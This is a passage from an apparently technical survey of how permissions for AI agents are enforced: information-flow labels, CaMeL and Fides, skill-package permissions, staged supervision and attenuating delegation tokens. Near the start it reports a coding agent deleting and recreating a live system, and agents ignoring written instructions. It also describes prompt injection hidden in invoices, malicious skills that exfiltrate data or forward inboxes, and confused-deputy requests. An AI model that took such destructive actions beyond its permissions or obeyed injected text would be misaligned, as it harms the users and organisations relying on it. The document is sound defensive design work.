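Amazon disputes more of the third case. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported in early 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system, causing a 13-hour outage the previous December. Amazon blames a misconfigured role (the set of permissions under which the work ran) and says any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region. It told the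 newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets production access. The Financial Times also reported a second incident, and Amazon calls the claim that it affected its cloud business "entirely false".

Amazon concedes in its defence that the role should not have allowed the mistake, whether Kiro or the engineer made it. In the other two cases, written instructions told the agent not to do what it did, but nothing between the agent and the live data enforced them.

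### Permission to read and permission to pass on

An agent can do harm with data it was entitled to read. Suppose the company extends the clerk's grant so that the agent may look up bank details in the supplier register and email suppliers about problems with their invoices. The agent needs the register to check that an invoice names the right account, but it has no reason to send one supplier's account number to another. A check when the agent reads the register can't prevent that disclosure, because the read is legitimate and the disclosure comes later, perhaps in a sentence the model has reworded.

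Information-flow control addresses the second step. It attaches a label to data at the source, carries the label through every computation that uses the data, and checks it when something is about to leave. A simple scheme has two labels, public and secret, and anything computed from secret data becomes secret. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe a finer scheme in which a label is the set of people who may read the data. When an output draws on several inputs, its readers are those allowed to read all of them:

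*R(output) = R(input₁) ∩ R(input₂) ∩ … ∩ R(inputₙ)*

Suppose two suppliers, Alder and Birch, each have bank details on file. The clerk and the treasurer may read both sets of details, and each supplier may read its own. Only the clerk and the treasurer may read a summary that combines the two, so the agent may not send it to either supplier. The two-label scheme would mark all three documents secret, which would block Alder from receiving its own account number.

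Labels can also record integrity, meaning how much the system trusts the data's source. An email from a stranger gets a low-integrity label, and so does everything a model writes after reading it. The enforcement point can then refuse a payment or an outgoing message that depends on the stranger's text. For this purpose, Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping one record of who delegated authority to whom and another of where content came from, and checking both at each tool call.

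### How CaMeL and Fides track data

Labels are hard to track through a language model. In a conventional program, a monitor can follow a value as it is copied from one variable to another. A model mixes everything in its context, the text it is currently working from, and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced a given sentence. By default, the output takes the combined label of everything the model was given, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes as a cautious overestimate. After the agent reads one untrusted email, all its later actions would count as untrusted.

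CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, avoids this by splitting the work between two models. One plans the steps from the user's request without reading outside data, while the other processes that data but can't call tools. A conventional interpreter carries out the plan, records what each value was derived from, and checks the policy before each tool call. An instruction hidden in an invoice can corrupt the text extracted from it, but can't add a step to the plan.

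Fides, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides data from the planning model more selectively. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, Fides stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still pass the variable to another tool. If the planner needs a fact from the stored data, a second model with no tools reads the data and must answer in a fixed format. A "yes" or "no" answer carries little secret data and leaves almost no room for an attacker's instructions, so the policy can restrict it less than the full text.

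Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo. With suitable policies, it stopped every prompt-injection attack in the benchmark. Some attacks succeeded when the policy checks were off, so hiding data in variables was not enough alone. With the checks on, Fides completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, an early reasoning model. Hiding the data also reduced performance, since Fides did 6.3% worse than the basic planner with the checks off. These are 2024 models, and stronger ones may handle the variables better.

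The guarantee has two limits that matter outside the benchmark. First, Fides tracks data that flows into an output, but an agent can also reveal information by choosing whether to act. If it emails Alder only when Birch's account number has changed, the email contains none of Birch's data, but Alder could learn from its arrival that something happened. Second, a short answer can still do a lot of damage. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that must answer "yes" or "no" to whether a draft may leave the company. The format restricts the answer, but the source may have no right to make that decision.

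### Rules that depend on what the agent has read

A simpler way to control disclosure is to let the agent's own history reduce its permissions. David Brewer and Michael Nash gave the classic version in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), which formalized a practice of financial firms. A consultant who advises one bank must not read the confidential files of a competing bank. At first the consultant may choose either, but the first choice rules out the other. In the model, a consultant may read a new file *o* if every file *p* that the consultant has already read meets this condition:

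*company(p) = company(o) or conflict(p) ≠ conflict(o)*

Here *conflict* means the group of competitors that a file's company belongs to. Brewer and Nash also barred a consultant who can read one company's confidential data from writing to another company's files. Otherwise, the consultant could copy a bank's secrets into an oil company's file, where a colleague who advises a rival bank could read them.

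For an agent, the usual adaptation removes the permission to send anything outside once the agent has read restricted data. If *H(t)* is everything the agent has read by time *t*, the condition is:

*external email at time t is allowed only if H(t) ∩ Restricted = ∅*

No administrator has to withdraw the permission, and the email's contents don't matter. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a more flexible form, a running label that sums up everything the computation has observed. For instance, a web page from an untrusted site lowers the integrity of everything that follows. A sub-agent can do the reading separately and return a sealed result, and the main agent's label changes only if the main agent opens the result.

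The table applies three versions to the supplier emails. The first forbids email to outside addresses after the agent reads any restricted data. The second keeps one set of permitted readers for the whole session, and the third keeps a separate set for each value, as CaMeL and Fides can. Bank details are restricted, and the only invoice the agent has read is Alder's.

| What the agent has read, and the email it wants to send to Alder | No outside email | Readers per session | Readers per value |
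|---|---|---|---|
| No bank details; asks for a missing order number | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Alder's bank details; asks for the order number | refused | allowed | allowed |
| Alder's and Birch's; asks for the order number | refused | refused | allowed |
| Alder's and Birch's; quotes Alder's account number | refused | refused | allowed |
| Alder's and Birch's; quotes Birch's account number | refused | refused | refused |

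Only the last email would disclose anything to the wrong company. The first version is easy to build and hard to evade, but it blocks three harmless emails to stop that one. The third blocks none of the harmless emails, but it works only if the planning model never saw Birch's account number. Once the number is in the model's context, cautious tracking must treat everything the model writes as dependent on it.

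An agent that sends all its questions before opening the register gets more done than one that alternates between the two. An attacker could exploit this by hiding text in an invoice that persuades the agent to look up bank details immediately. This would leak nothing, but the agent couldn't write to any supplier for the rest of the hour. The history must also carry over between sessions, because the rule has no effect if the agent saves an account number in its notes and the next session starts with an empty history.

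### Wrong labels and blocked work

These methods all depend on correct labels. If a supplier types its account number into the comments field of an invoice, and the company classes all invoices as internal, the number enters the system with the wrong label and keeps it through every later step. Zhou and Zhang note that trusted code around each tool assigns the labels in Fides, so a mistake in that code defeats a policy that is otherwise perfectly enforced. Hu and colleagues describe signing an object's attributes cryptographically, which shows whether anyone has changed them since, but not whether the original classification was correct.

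Cautious labelling restricts more and more of the work in a long task, because labels only get stricter as data combine. Researchers call this problem label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, marked some calls as sensitive, and divided the work among five agents linked in various ways. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had been exposed to it.

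The arrangement of the agents made a modest difference. With four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central orchestrator raised the loss by about five percentage points over an ideal layout in which agents that needed each other's results communicated directly. A ring raised it by about three. The loss rose because each extra agent that relayed sensitive data took on its label. Using more agents reduced the loss but could multiply the connections to monitor. Giving all the sensitive calls to a few agents also helped, though no layout removed the problem. The simulation probably overstates the loss in practice, since a sensitive label doesn't always block a call. It had no way to relax a label, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that real systems need one.

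*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the two established kinds of exception. Declassification permits a specified release of sensitive information, and endorsement lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. *Agent libOS* (2026) restates an older classification, which sorts release rules by what may be released, who may release it, where and when. To allow the blocked question to Alder, the treasurer could approve a rule that releases an order number and a fixed sentence to the email address on file, while the invoice is unpaid. Conventional software could fill in the template from Alder's invoice, so the message would contain nothing the model had written. The agent could then ask about missing order numbers as often as needed, but any question outside the template would have to wait for a person.

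Research systems designed to make such exceptions less rigid differ in how much they let a model decide. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each labelled piece of a model's input influenced its output, then tests whether a second language model can use that estimate and the context to allow or deny the action. In *Agent libOS*, a model can block a release or refer it to someone else, but can't authorize it. The second design is safer for bank details because a model's mistake delays an email instead of leaking an account number, but it also leaves more work blocked. Neither design helps after a wrong release, because the recipient's systems don't enforce the labels and the company can't recall an account number that Alder has already read.

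## Skills as the unit of permission

Operations, environments and data classes divide an agent's work the way a computer system does, but people usually delegate by kind of work. For example, they may allow one agent to match invoices with purchase orders and another to prepare payments. Agent developers call a kind of work a skill, and several systems now attach permissions to skills. But developers use the word for three things: a service that an agent advertises to other agents, a package of instructions and code that an agent loads, and an ability that an agent has demonstrated.

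### Skills that an agent advertises

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is an open standard for passing work between agents that different companies may have built. Under A2A, each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its name, address, login methods and skills. Each skill on the card can have its own security requirements. An abridged card for the accounts-payable agent could look like this, with the scopes in the compact notation of the protocol's sample card:

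```json
{
  "name": "Accounts-payable agent",
  "securitySchemes": {
    "company_login": {
      "openIdConnectSecurityScheme": {
        "openIdConnectUrl": "https://login.example.com/.well-known/openid-configuration"
      }
    }
  },
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "match-invoice",
      "description": "Compares an invoice with its purchase order",
      "securityRequirements": [{ "company_login": ["invoices:read"] }]
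    },
    {
      "id": "draft-payment",
      "description": "Prepares a payment for a person to release",
      "securityRequirements": [{ "company_login": ["invoices:read", "payments:draft"] }]
    }
  ]
}
```

Another agent that only needs an invoice checked can determine that a token for `invoices:read` is enough. Requirements for individual skills are optional, and the protocol's sample card sets requirements only for the agent as a whole.

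Per-skill permissions are also hard to enforce. The protocol lets the receiving agent base its decision on the skill requested, but version 1.0, released in March 2026, gives the caller no standard way to request one. A message has fields for its own identifier, its task, the sender's role and the content, but none for the skill. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from an open project that builds identity tools for agents, explains that the receiving agent has to infer the skill from the content, which may be free text.

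Suppose a caller whose token covers only `invoices:read` writes, "Check invoice A-117 and get it ready for payment." The receiving agent's model may classify this as matching an invoice, find the token sufficient, and then draft the payment with the agent's own credentials. The agent has then become a confused deputy, even though it performed the check listed on its card. A check at the finance system can still stop the draft if it covers the caller's authority as well as the agent's. AGNTCY's existing policy system works at that point, with rules that name tools and allow them, deny them or require approval. But by then the agent may have made several other calls for a request it should have refused on arrival.

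### Declaring a skill can only narrow permission

AGNTCY proposes letting the caller name the skill in the message's `metadata` field, which A2A reserves for extensions. For the invoice check, the declaration could be:

```json
{
  "skillId": "match-invoice",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "resources": ["invoice:A-117"]
}
```

The receiver would then combine the declaration with what it already permits:

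*allowed = C ∩ D*

Here *C* is everything the receiver permits this caller to request, and *D* is everything the declaration covers. If a caller has access to both `match-invoice` and `draft-payment` but declares only `match-invoice`, it can't draft a payment in that request. A caller without access to `draft-payment` gains nothing by declaring it. If the receiver accepted the declaration as proof of permission, any caller could use any skill by declaring it.

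The receiver must also compare the declared skill with the work requested, since a caller can declare matching and then use the text of its request to ask for a draft. AGNTCY would have the receiver refuse such a request or pause it for approval. That comparison depends on how the model interprets the text, so the finance system still needs its own check. Nobody has registered this extension yet, and an agent that doesn't support it would ignore the declaration and act as before. A caller that wants the protection should first check the agent card to confirm that the receiver supports the extension.

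### What a pause for authorization leaves open

An agent may also find partway through a task that it needs more authority. Suppose the accounts-payable agent, working for an orchestrator, needs to draft a payment of €6,200. Under A2A, it can pause the task by setting its state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explain what it needs. The orchestrator can reject the request, ask someone else, or pass it up to the clerk by pausing its own task. Any new credential should go directly to the agent that asked, because sending it back down the chain may expose it to every agent on the way. AGNTCY describes this pause as new in version 1.0, but A2A's May 2025 documentation already had an `auth-required` state for agents that needed credentials for another system.

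A2A standardizes how an agent asks for approval but not what the approval covers. If the clerk approves, the approval could cover this one draft, every draft up to €10,000, or anything the agent needs before 11:00. A working draft of the specification, which AGNTCY quotes, confirms that A2A doesn't define an approval's scope, its format, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Under the working specification, agents must not treat the pause itself as permission or assume that a credential obtained during it covers later messages in the same task. The agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension must define the rest, so two companies' agents may interpret one approval differently. AGNTCY has sketched a token that names the task, the action and the one service the action may affect, but it doesn't issue such tokens yet.

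### Skill packages and their tool lists

A skill package is a folder that tells an agent how to do one kind of work. Agent Skills' *Specification*, an open format used by several AI tools, requires only a file called `SKILL.md`. The file starts with a header, in which a name and description are mandatory, and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. A package for matching invoices might begin:

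```
---
name: invoice-matching
description: Compares invoices with purchase orders. Use before drafting payments.
allowed-tools: Read Bash(python3:*)
---
Read the invoice and its purchase order.
Run scripts/compare.py on both and report any differences.
```

At startup, the agent loads only the names and descriptions of its packages. It reads the full instructions when a task seems to require them and opens the other files as needed. A package can therefore change the agent's plan before the agent calls any tool.

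The `allowed-tools` line is closer to a waiver of permission prompts than a restriction on tools. Agent Skills defines it as a list of "pre-approved" tools and labels it experimental, with support that varies between products. The software developer Willison (2025) called the whole format "heavily under-specified". Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, is more specific. Until the user sends another message, the agent can use the listed tools without asking, and every other tool stays available under the user's normal settings. In the example, the agent can run any Python command without a prompt, and it can still send email if the user's settings allow it. If the line were deleted, the agent would have the same tools but would have to ask the user more often.

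A skill package can therefore waive prompts for itself. Claude Code applies the waiver even in an automated run in a folder the user has never marked as trusted, and Anthropic advises users to review the lines that waive prompts before running the agent on someone else's code. An organisation can make Claude Code ignore those lines in project and personal skills. A skill can also list tools under `disallowed-tools`, which makes them unavailable until the user's next message. This field is Claude Code's own addition. The open skill format has a field for waiving prompts but none for removing tools, and Anthropic's web service rejects uploaded skills that include fields outside that format.

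Developers can make the same mistake with Anthropic's kit for building agents. If they set `allowed_tools` to `Read` and also choose the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the agent can still edit files and run commands.

### Enforcing a package's permissions

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) enforces limits on skill packages through permissions modelled on those of Android apps. Each package has a manifest that lists the permissions it may use and any conditions on them, such as staying inside one folder. Before each tool call, SkillGuard translates the call into a standard permission, such as `READ_FILE` or `POST_WEB`, and checks it against the manifest and any approvals the user has given. A single shell command can do many things, so a helper agent with read-only access first examines the command and any scripts it runs. If that analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

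In one test, the attacker added a plausible backup step to a package for editing Word documents. The backup script sent the document to the attacker's server. Editing a document doesn't require sending anything to the web, so the manifest didn't include `POST_WEB`, and SkillGuard blocked the script.

Pan and colleagues tested 50 skills with three agents. Some attacks were disguised as part of the work, like the backup step, and others were obvious. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and, for the runs with disguised attacks, how often the agent completed the user's task. Each cell gives the result without SkillGuard first, then with it.

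| Agent and model | Disguised attacks | Obvious attacks | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard roughly halved successful attacks, but more than half of the disguised ones still worked on Gemini. The whole loss in completed tasks came from Codex, probably because the manifests left out permissions it needed for its way of working. Claude Code's low attack rates partly reflect weaker performance, since an agent that struggles with complicated tasks often fails to carry out the attack too. The models also processed about a quarter more text with SkillGuard.

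Many of the remaining attacks needed only permissions that the package already had. One was an instruction for an email skill to forward the entire inbox to an outside address, which takes the same permissions as sending a normal message. Another was an instruction for the document skill to replace politically sensitive words, which takes the same permissions as any other edit. Limits on arguments, such as a list of permitted recipients, would stop the forwarding but do little about the changed words, because the harm is in the content.

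The test conditions understated SkillGuard's protection in one way and overstated it in another. The experiment automatically approved every declared permission, though a careful user might have refused some. But two of the researchers wrote each manifest after studying the safe version of the skill, whereas in a public marketplace an attacker who publishes a skill would also write its manifest. The attacker could declare web access for a believable purpose, such as looking up exchange rates, and SkillGuard would then allow the upload unless the user or the marketplace questioned the declaration.

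### Skills that do more than the task needs

Packages can also exceed their purpose without any outside attack. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes "deep-work", a published skill that records sessions of concentrated work and charts them. When a user asks for the chart, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with the user's command history and details of their computer.

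Whether an action is excessive depends on the request. Sending a report out would be fine if the user had asked for that. Wu and colleagues therefore judge each action *a* against a particular request *p*:

*excessive(a, p) = not authorized(a, p) or unnecessary(a, p)*

An action is unnecessary if the agent can do what the user asked without it. SkillScope maps the steps in a skill's instructions and code, picks out those that don't fit the skill's stated purpose, and generates realistic requests. For each request, it checks whether the user authorized the suspicious step and reruns the skill without that step. It then rewrites the skill so that a step confirmed as excessive runs only when the request calls for it.

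Wu and colleagues applied SkillScope to 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive behaviour in 6,590, or 9.6%. The survey covers what skills do rather than what they declare, and it can miss behaviour that the generated requests never trigger. On 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope had an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of 94.53%. The rewritten skills took 88.56% fewer excessive actions and still completed every test task.

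Pan and colleagues examined 1,260 skills from one marketplace and found that 784 contained explicit instructions to use a file, website or other resource. About half of the permissions involved were in their "dangerous" category. A skill may need a dangerous permission for legitimate work, so these figures don't show how many skills request more permissions than they need.

SkillScope's definition is stricter than some companies would want. Suppose the invoice-matching package writes each comparison to an audit log. The clerk asked only for a comparison and would get the same answer without the log, so the test could mark logging as unnecessary even though company policy may require it. An automated rewrite therefore has to account for the organisation's policy as well as the user's request.

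### When a package changes

SkillGuard keeps its limits outside the package, while SkillScope changes the package itself, a distinction Zhou and Zhang also make. The difference matters when the developer releases a new version, because the new files can replace SkillScope's corrections. Wu and colleagues suggest that marketplaces run the analysis again before publishing an update. Pan and colleagues' threat model also includes a developer who releases a harmless skill, waits for people to install it and then adds malicious instructions.

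A skill can change in the middle of a task. Anthropic says Claude Code detects edits to local skills without a restart. It also checks for changes to skills stored in the user's online account about every ten minutes while someone is working. Instructions already in the conversation don't change, but the agent can receive the new text when it next invokes the skill. If the clerk reviewed `invoice-matching` at 10:00, the agent may be following different instructions under the same name by 10:30.

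A permission should therefore apply to a skill's specific contents, not its name. The open format doesn't help much, since a version number is only an optional note in the header. A system could instead store a cryptographic hash with the permission. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever any file in the skill's folder changes. If it no longer matched, the agent would keep using the approved copy or stop using the skill until someone had checked the new one.

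How much checking a new version needs depends on what changed. As with Progent's rules, a request for more permissions needs approval, and a reduction can take effect at once. An update that requests the same permissions is the difficult case, because the altered email skill in Pan and colleagues' test needed no new permissions to forward the inbox. An automatic scan may be enough for a skill that only formats text, but a skill that can send messages or draft payments deserves a review of the changed instructions and code, even if its manifest is unchanged.

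Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, a related system for tools in which the provider signs each version of a tool's definition together with the permissions it requires. A signature on a skill would show who published the new version, but not whether the publisher had become careless or malicious. Neither a signature nor a fingerprint covers instructions that the skill downloads from a website when it runs, so a reviewer would have to forbid such downloads or treat them as untrusted data.

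### Permission that grows with a record of good work

An agent card describes what its publisher thinks the agent does well, and a package describes how to do the work. Neither contains evidence that the agent succeeds. Some organisations therefore supervise an agent closely at first and relax the supervision as good results accumulate.

A prescribing pilot in Utah works this way. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes an AI system from Nolla Health that can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

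The stages relax supervision, while the short list limits what the system can prescribe. This combination is sensible because the list limits the harm a mistake can do while the system's record is still short. The first stage also yields evidence at low risk, since a physician can correct a bad prescription before the patient receives it. The record has to include those corrections to be useful. If it counts only prescriptions that reached patients safely, it measures the system and the physician together, and doesn't show how the system will perform with less supervision.

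A good record says the most about common errors. Suppose a system makes severe errors at a fixed rate *r*, each case is independent, and reviewers catch every error. The chance of seeing none in *n* cases is:

*(1 − r)ⁿ*

| True rate of severe errors | None in 100 cases | None in 500 cases | None in 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 5% |
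| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 74% |

After 500 cases without a severe error, a severe error rate of 1 in 100 is very unlikely, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 is still consistent with the record. Ruling out the lower rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 cases without a severe error. Whether 500 cases are enough therefore depends on how bad the worst error could be. That many may be plenty for creams that a patient can stop using, but far too few for drugs that could kill someone.

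Sampling makes rare errors harder still to find. If a system wrote 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checked ten at random, a 1-in-1,000 severe error would occur about every five weeks, but the physician would see one only about every two years on average. Choosing unusual cases for review and having patients and pharmacists report problems would help.

The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. If none of the first 500 patients had a rash that only looked like acne, the record would reveal little about how the system handles such rashes. Utah also allows another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, but success with acne creams wouldn't justify giving Nolla's system that job. For the accounts-payable agent, 500 correct drafts in euros for familiar suppliers are weak evidence that it will correctly handle a first invoice from a new supplier in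 another currency. A permission based on performance should specify the kinds of case in the record, and all other cases should go back to a person. Someone also has to recognize the unfamiliar cases, and an agent that misreads a case may not notice that it is new.

Replacing the model weakens the evidence even when the work stays the same. In Pan and colleagues' tests, disguised attacks succeeded more often than obvious ones against the agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but less often against the one with GPT-5.4-mini. A company that switched models would face different kinds of mistakes. A new skill package or a change to the agent's instructions can have a similar effect.

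Restarting from zero after every change would be safe, but an agent whose developer updates it monthly might never leave the first stage. The company could instead run the new version on stored cases without letting it act, have a person examine every decision that differs from the old version's, and then repeat a shorter period of close supervision. This takes much less work than reviewing 500 new cases, but it can't reveal errors that both versions make and the original reviewer missed.

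Other people can also exploit an agent's good record. A dishonest supplier could send small, correct invoices until the company checked only a sample, and then send a false one for €4,900. The company can limit the damage by always reviewing changes of bank account and unusually large drafts, however well the agent has performed. After a few hundred good drafts, it could reasonably let the clerk stop checking each routine one, but the same record wouldn't justify letting the agent release payments, because the person who releases the money may be the only one left to catch a bad draft.

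## Delegation ceilings: how much a sub-agent can be given

The accounts-payable agent can act as an orchestrator for the 40 invoices, with one sub-agent that reads them and another that drafts payments. Those sub-agents can delegate parts of their own work in turn. An agent that delegates work usually has to delegate some authority too. The delegation ceiling is the most authority that any agent further down the chain can receive. Most designs set it at whatever the delegating agent holds, so that no agent can pass on more authority than it has, a property called attenuation.

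### An order on authority

Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), writes the rule as a relation between two sets:

*C(child) ⊆ C(parent)*

Here *C* is the set of calls that a token permits, where a call is a tool together with its arguments. If the rule holds at every handover, it bounds the whole chain:

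*C(Tₙ) ⊆ C(Tₙ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ C(T₀)*

*T₀* is the root token, which carries the clerk's original grant. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) uses a short induction to prove the same result for skills that call other skills. If each holder has no more authority than the one before it, the last has no more than the first, so the clerk doesn't need to know how many sub-agents the orchestrator will use.

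Two sets of permissions can also overlap without either containing the other. Suppose a sub-agent may draft payments of up to €3,000 for ten invoices and tries to pass on authority for one invoice of up to €4,000. The new grant covers fewer invoices but more money, so it isn't a subset, and the rule forbids it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, calls such a change lateral. In Shajari's scheme, an agent's authority can also rise and fall beneath a fixed ceiling. For example, after a market disruption, a trading agent could lose its authority to place live orders and be limited to making recommendations until new evidence justified restoring that authority.

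A ceiling can include prohibitions as well as permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a scope with four parts and combines two scopes like this:

*S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)*

*R* is the set of permitted resources, *A* the permitted types of action, *D* the permitted data classes, and *X* the pairs of actions that an agent may not combine. An agent that delegates can remove permissions and add forbidden pairs, but it can't do the reverse. If the orchestrator may not both read bank details and email outsiders, every agent below it inherits the ban. The precision of the ban depends on how finely the system divides actions into types. If all messages count as one type, the ban can't distinguish an email to a supplier from a note to the clerk.

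Wei and Xiong prove that delegation can't increase authority if the credential states the actual limits and the enforcement point can evaluate them. The scope label `payments:draft` doesn't meet the first condition because it states no amount. An orchestrator that holds only this label has no limit to lower, so it can pass on all of its drafting authority or none. The checks are fast. Wei and Xiong cite a technical report on cA2A, a system that checks delegation between agents using A2A. In a test of 5,400 generated chains, cA2A took about 0.22 milliseconds to verify each link.

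### From capabilities to signed tokens

Niyikiza traces attenuation to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn, which introduced capabilities. These are unforgeable references, and Hardy later proposed them as the remedy for the confused compiler. On one computer, the operating system can guard these references, so a program can pass one on with fewer rights but can't create one with more rights. Across a network, no single system guards them, so the credential itself has to resist tampering.

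Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues presented in 2014, achieve this with a chain of authentication codes. The code for each step depends on the previous one:

*tag₀ = HMAC(secret, identifier)*

*tagᵢ = HMAC(tagᵢ₋₁, conditionᵢ)*

HMAC turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. To narrow a macaroon, its holder adds a condition such as "amount at most €3,000", computes a new tag, and passes on the new tag but not the old one. The recipient can't recover the old tag from the new one, so it can't remove the condition. The service checks every condition in the list, so adding one can never widen the permission.

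The service needs the original secret to check a macaroon's tags, and anyone with that secret can create new macaroons. That is acceptable inside one company but dangerous when another company's server does the checking. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) rejects macaroons for this reason. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token with a public key that cannot be used to create one. Biscuit expresses its conditions in a variant of Datalog, a logic language, so every service that checks Biscuits has to run a logic engine.

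### A server or the holder

OAuth already has a method for obtaining a narrower token, called token exchange, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693. The orchestrator sends its token to the authorization server and requests a narrower one for the invoice reader. The server decides what to issue. If the reader later passes work to the payment drafter, the server issues another token, which could contain:

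```json
{
  "sub": "clerk",
  "scope": "payments:draft",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-drafter",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-reader",
      "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` field names the agent acting now, and the nested ones name the agents before it. Asor points out that the nested entries serve only as an audit history. The finance system bases its decision on the clerk, the scope and the current agent. The token lists who took part but not what scope each of them held, so the finance system has to trust that the server narrowed the scope correctly.

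The server can apply current policy at each handover and refuse one that looks wrong, but if it is down or unreachable, no agent can delegate. Transaction tokens, another OAuth format, carry the details of one request through a company's internal services. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends them so that `act` identifies the agent and `sub` identifies the principal it acts for. This improves the record of who did what, but it doesn't prove that authority narrowed from one agent to the next.

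The holder of an attenuating token makes the narrower token itself, without contacting a server. It signs the new token with its own private key and passes it on with all the earlier tokens. The finance system needs only the root issuer's public key to check the whole chain. A token usually takes 1–4 kilobytes, so even a chain of two can exceed many web servers' limit on request headers. Niyikiza recommends sending the chain in the body of the request.

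### The six conditions

Niyikiza published the first version of the draft in March 2026 and revised it in June. In both versions, every link in a chain must meet six conditions, which the draft calls invariants.

| Condition | What the enforcement point checks |
|---|---|
| Signer | The parent's holder signed the child |
| Depth | The child is exactly one step deeper, is within the maximum, and doesn't raise the maximum |
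| Lifetime | The child expires no later than its parent and isn't dated earlier |
| Tools and arguments | The parent has every tool that the child has, and each of the child's argument limits is at least as strict |
| Link to the parent | The child contains a cryptographic hash of that exact parent token |
| Possession of the key | The caller has signed this call with the private key of the last token's holder |

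The hash linking a child token to its parent matters when one agent has several similar grants. Suppose the orchestrator has tokens for Friday's and Monday's batches that permit the same calls, and it makes a child token for Friday's work. Without the hash, someone could attach the child to Monday's token. The signer, depth, lifetime and permissions could all still be valid, but the payment would be tied to Monday's approvals and audit trail instead of Friday's.

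Proof of possession makes a copied token useless by itself, because the holder must sign the tool's name, the arguments and the time of each call with a private key. In June 2026, Neil Madden objected on the OAuth mailing list that parent tokens stay valid after a child is made, whereas someone who narrows a macaroon passes on only the new tag. He asked what would stop the last agent in a chain from using the root token it had received. Niyikiza (2026) replied that the agent would also need the root holder's private key. Parent tokens are meant to stay valid, because an orchestrator often makes several child tokens and still has work of its own. Niyikiza conceded that the format lacks the protection macaroons get from passing on only the new tag, and that a stolen key exposes its holder's full authority until the token expires or someone revokes it.

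### The invoice chain with values

Suppose the authorization server gives the orchestrator a root token at 10:00. At 10:02, the orchestrator makes the invoice reader a narrower token that covers ten invoices. At 10:10, after reading the first invoice, the reader makes a token for the payment drafter.

| | Orchestrator | Invoice reader | Payment drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, and maximum depth | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
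| Expires | 11:00 | 10:40 | 10:15 |
| May read | A-101 to A-140 | A-101 to A-110 | nothing |
| May draft payments for | A-101 to A-140 | A-101 to A-110 | A-101 |
| To which accounts | those on file for the 40 | those on file for the ten | the one on file for A-101 |
| Amount | €0–5,000 | €0–3,000 | exactly €1,850 |

In Niyikiza's format, the drafter's limits would look like this:

```json
"draft_payment": {
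  "invoice":  { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "A-101" },
  "account":  { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "account on file for A-101" },
  "currency": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "EUR" },
  "amount":   { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": 1850 }
}
```

Each of the format's built-in limits applies to a single argument, so the orchestrator's token can't match invoices with accounts. It would allow a payment for A-101 to the account on file for A-102. The drafter's token prevents this because it permits only one invoice and one account, which also reduces the amount at risk.

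Suppose that at 10:12, hidden text in invoice A-104 causes the reader to make the drafter another token, for a payment of up to €4,800. The reader can create this token, and its signature is valid. When the drafter uses it, the finance system compares €4,800 with the reader's own limit of €3,000 and refuses the chain. A check against the root token alone would have accepted the chain, because €4,800 is within the orchestrator's limit.

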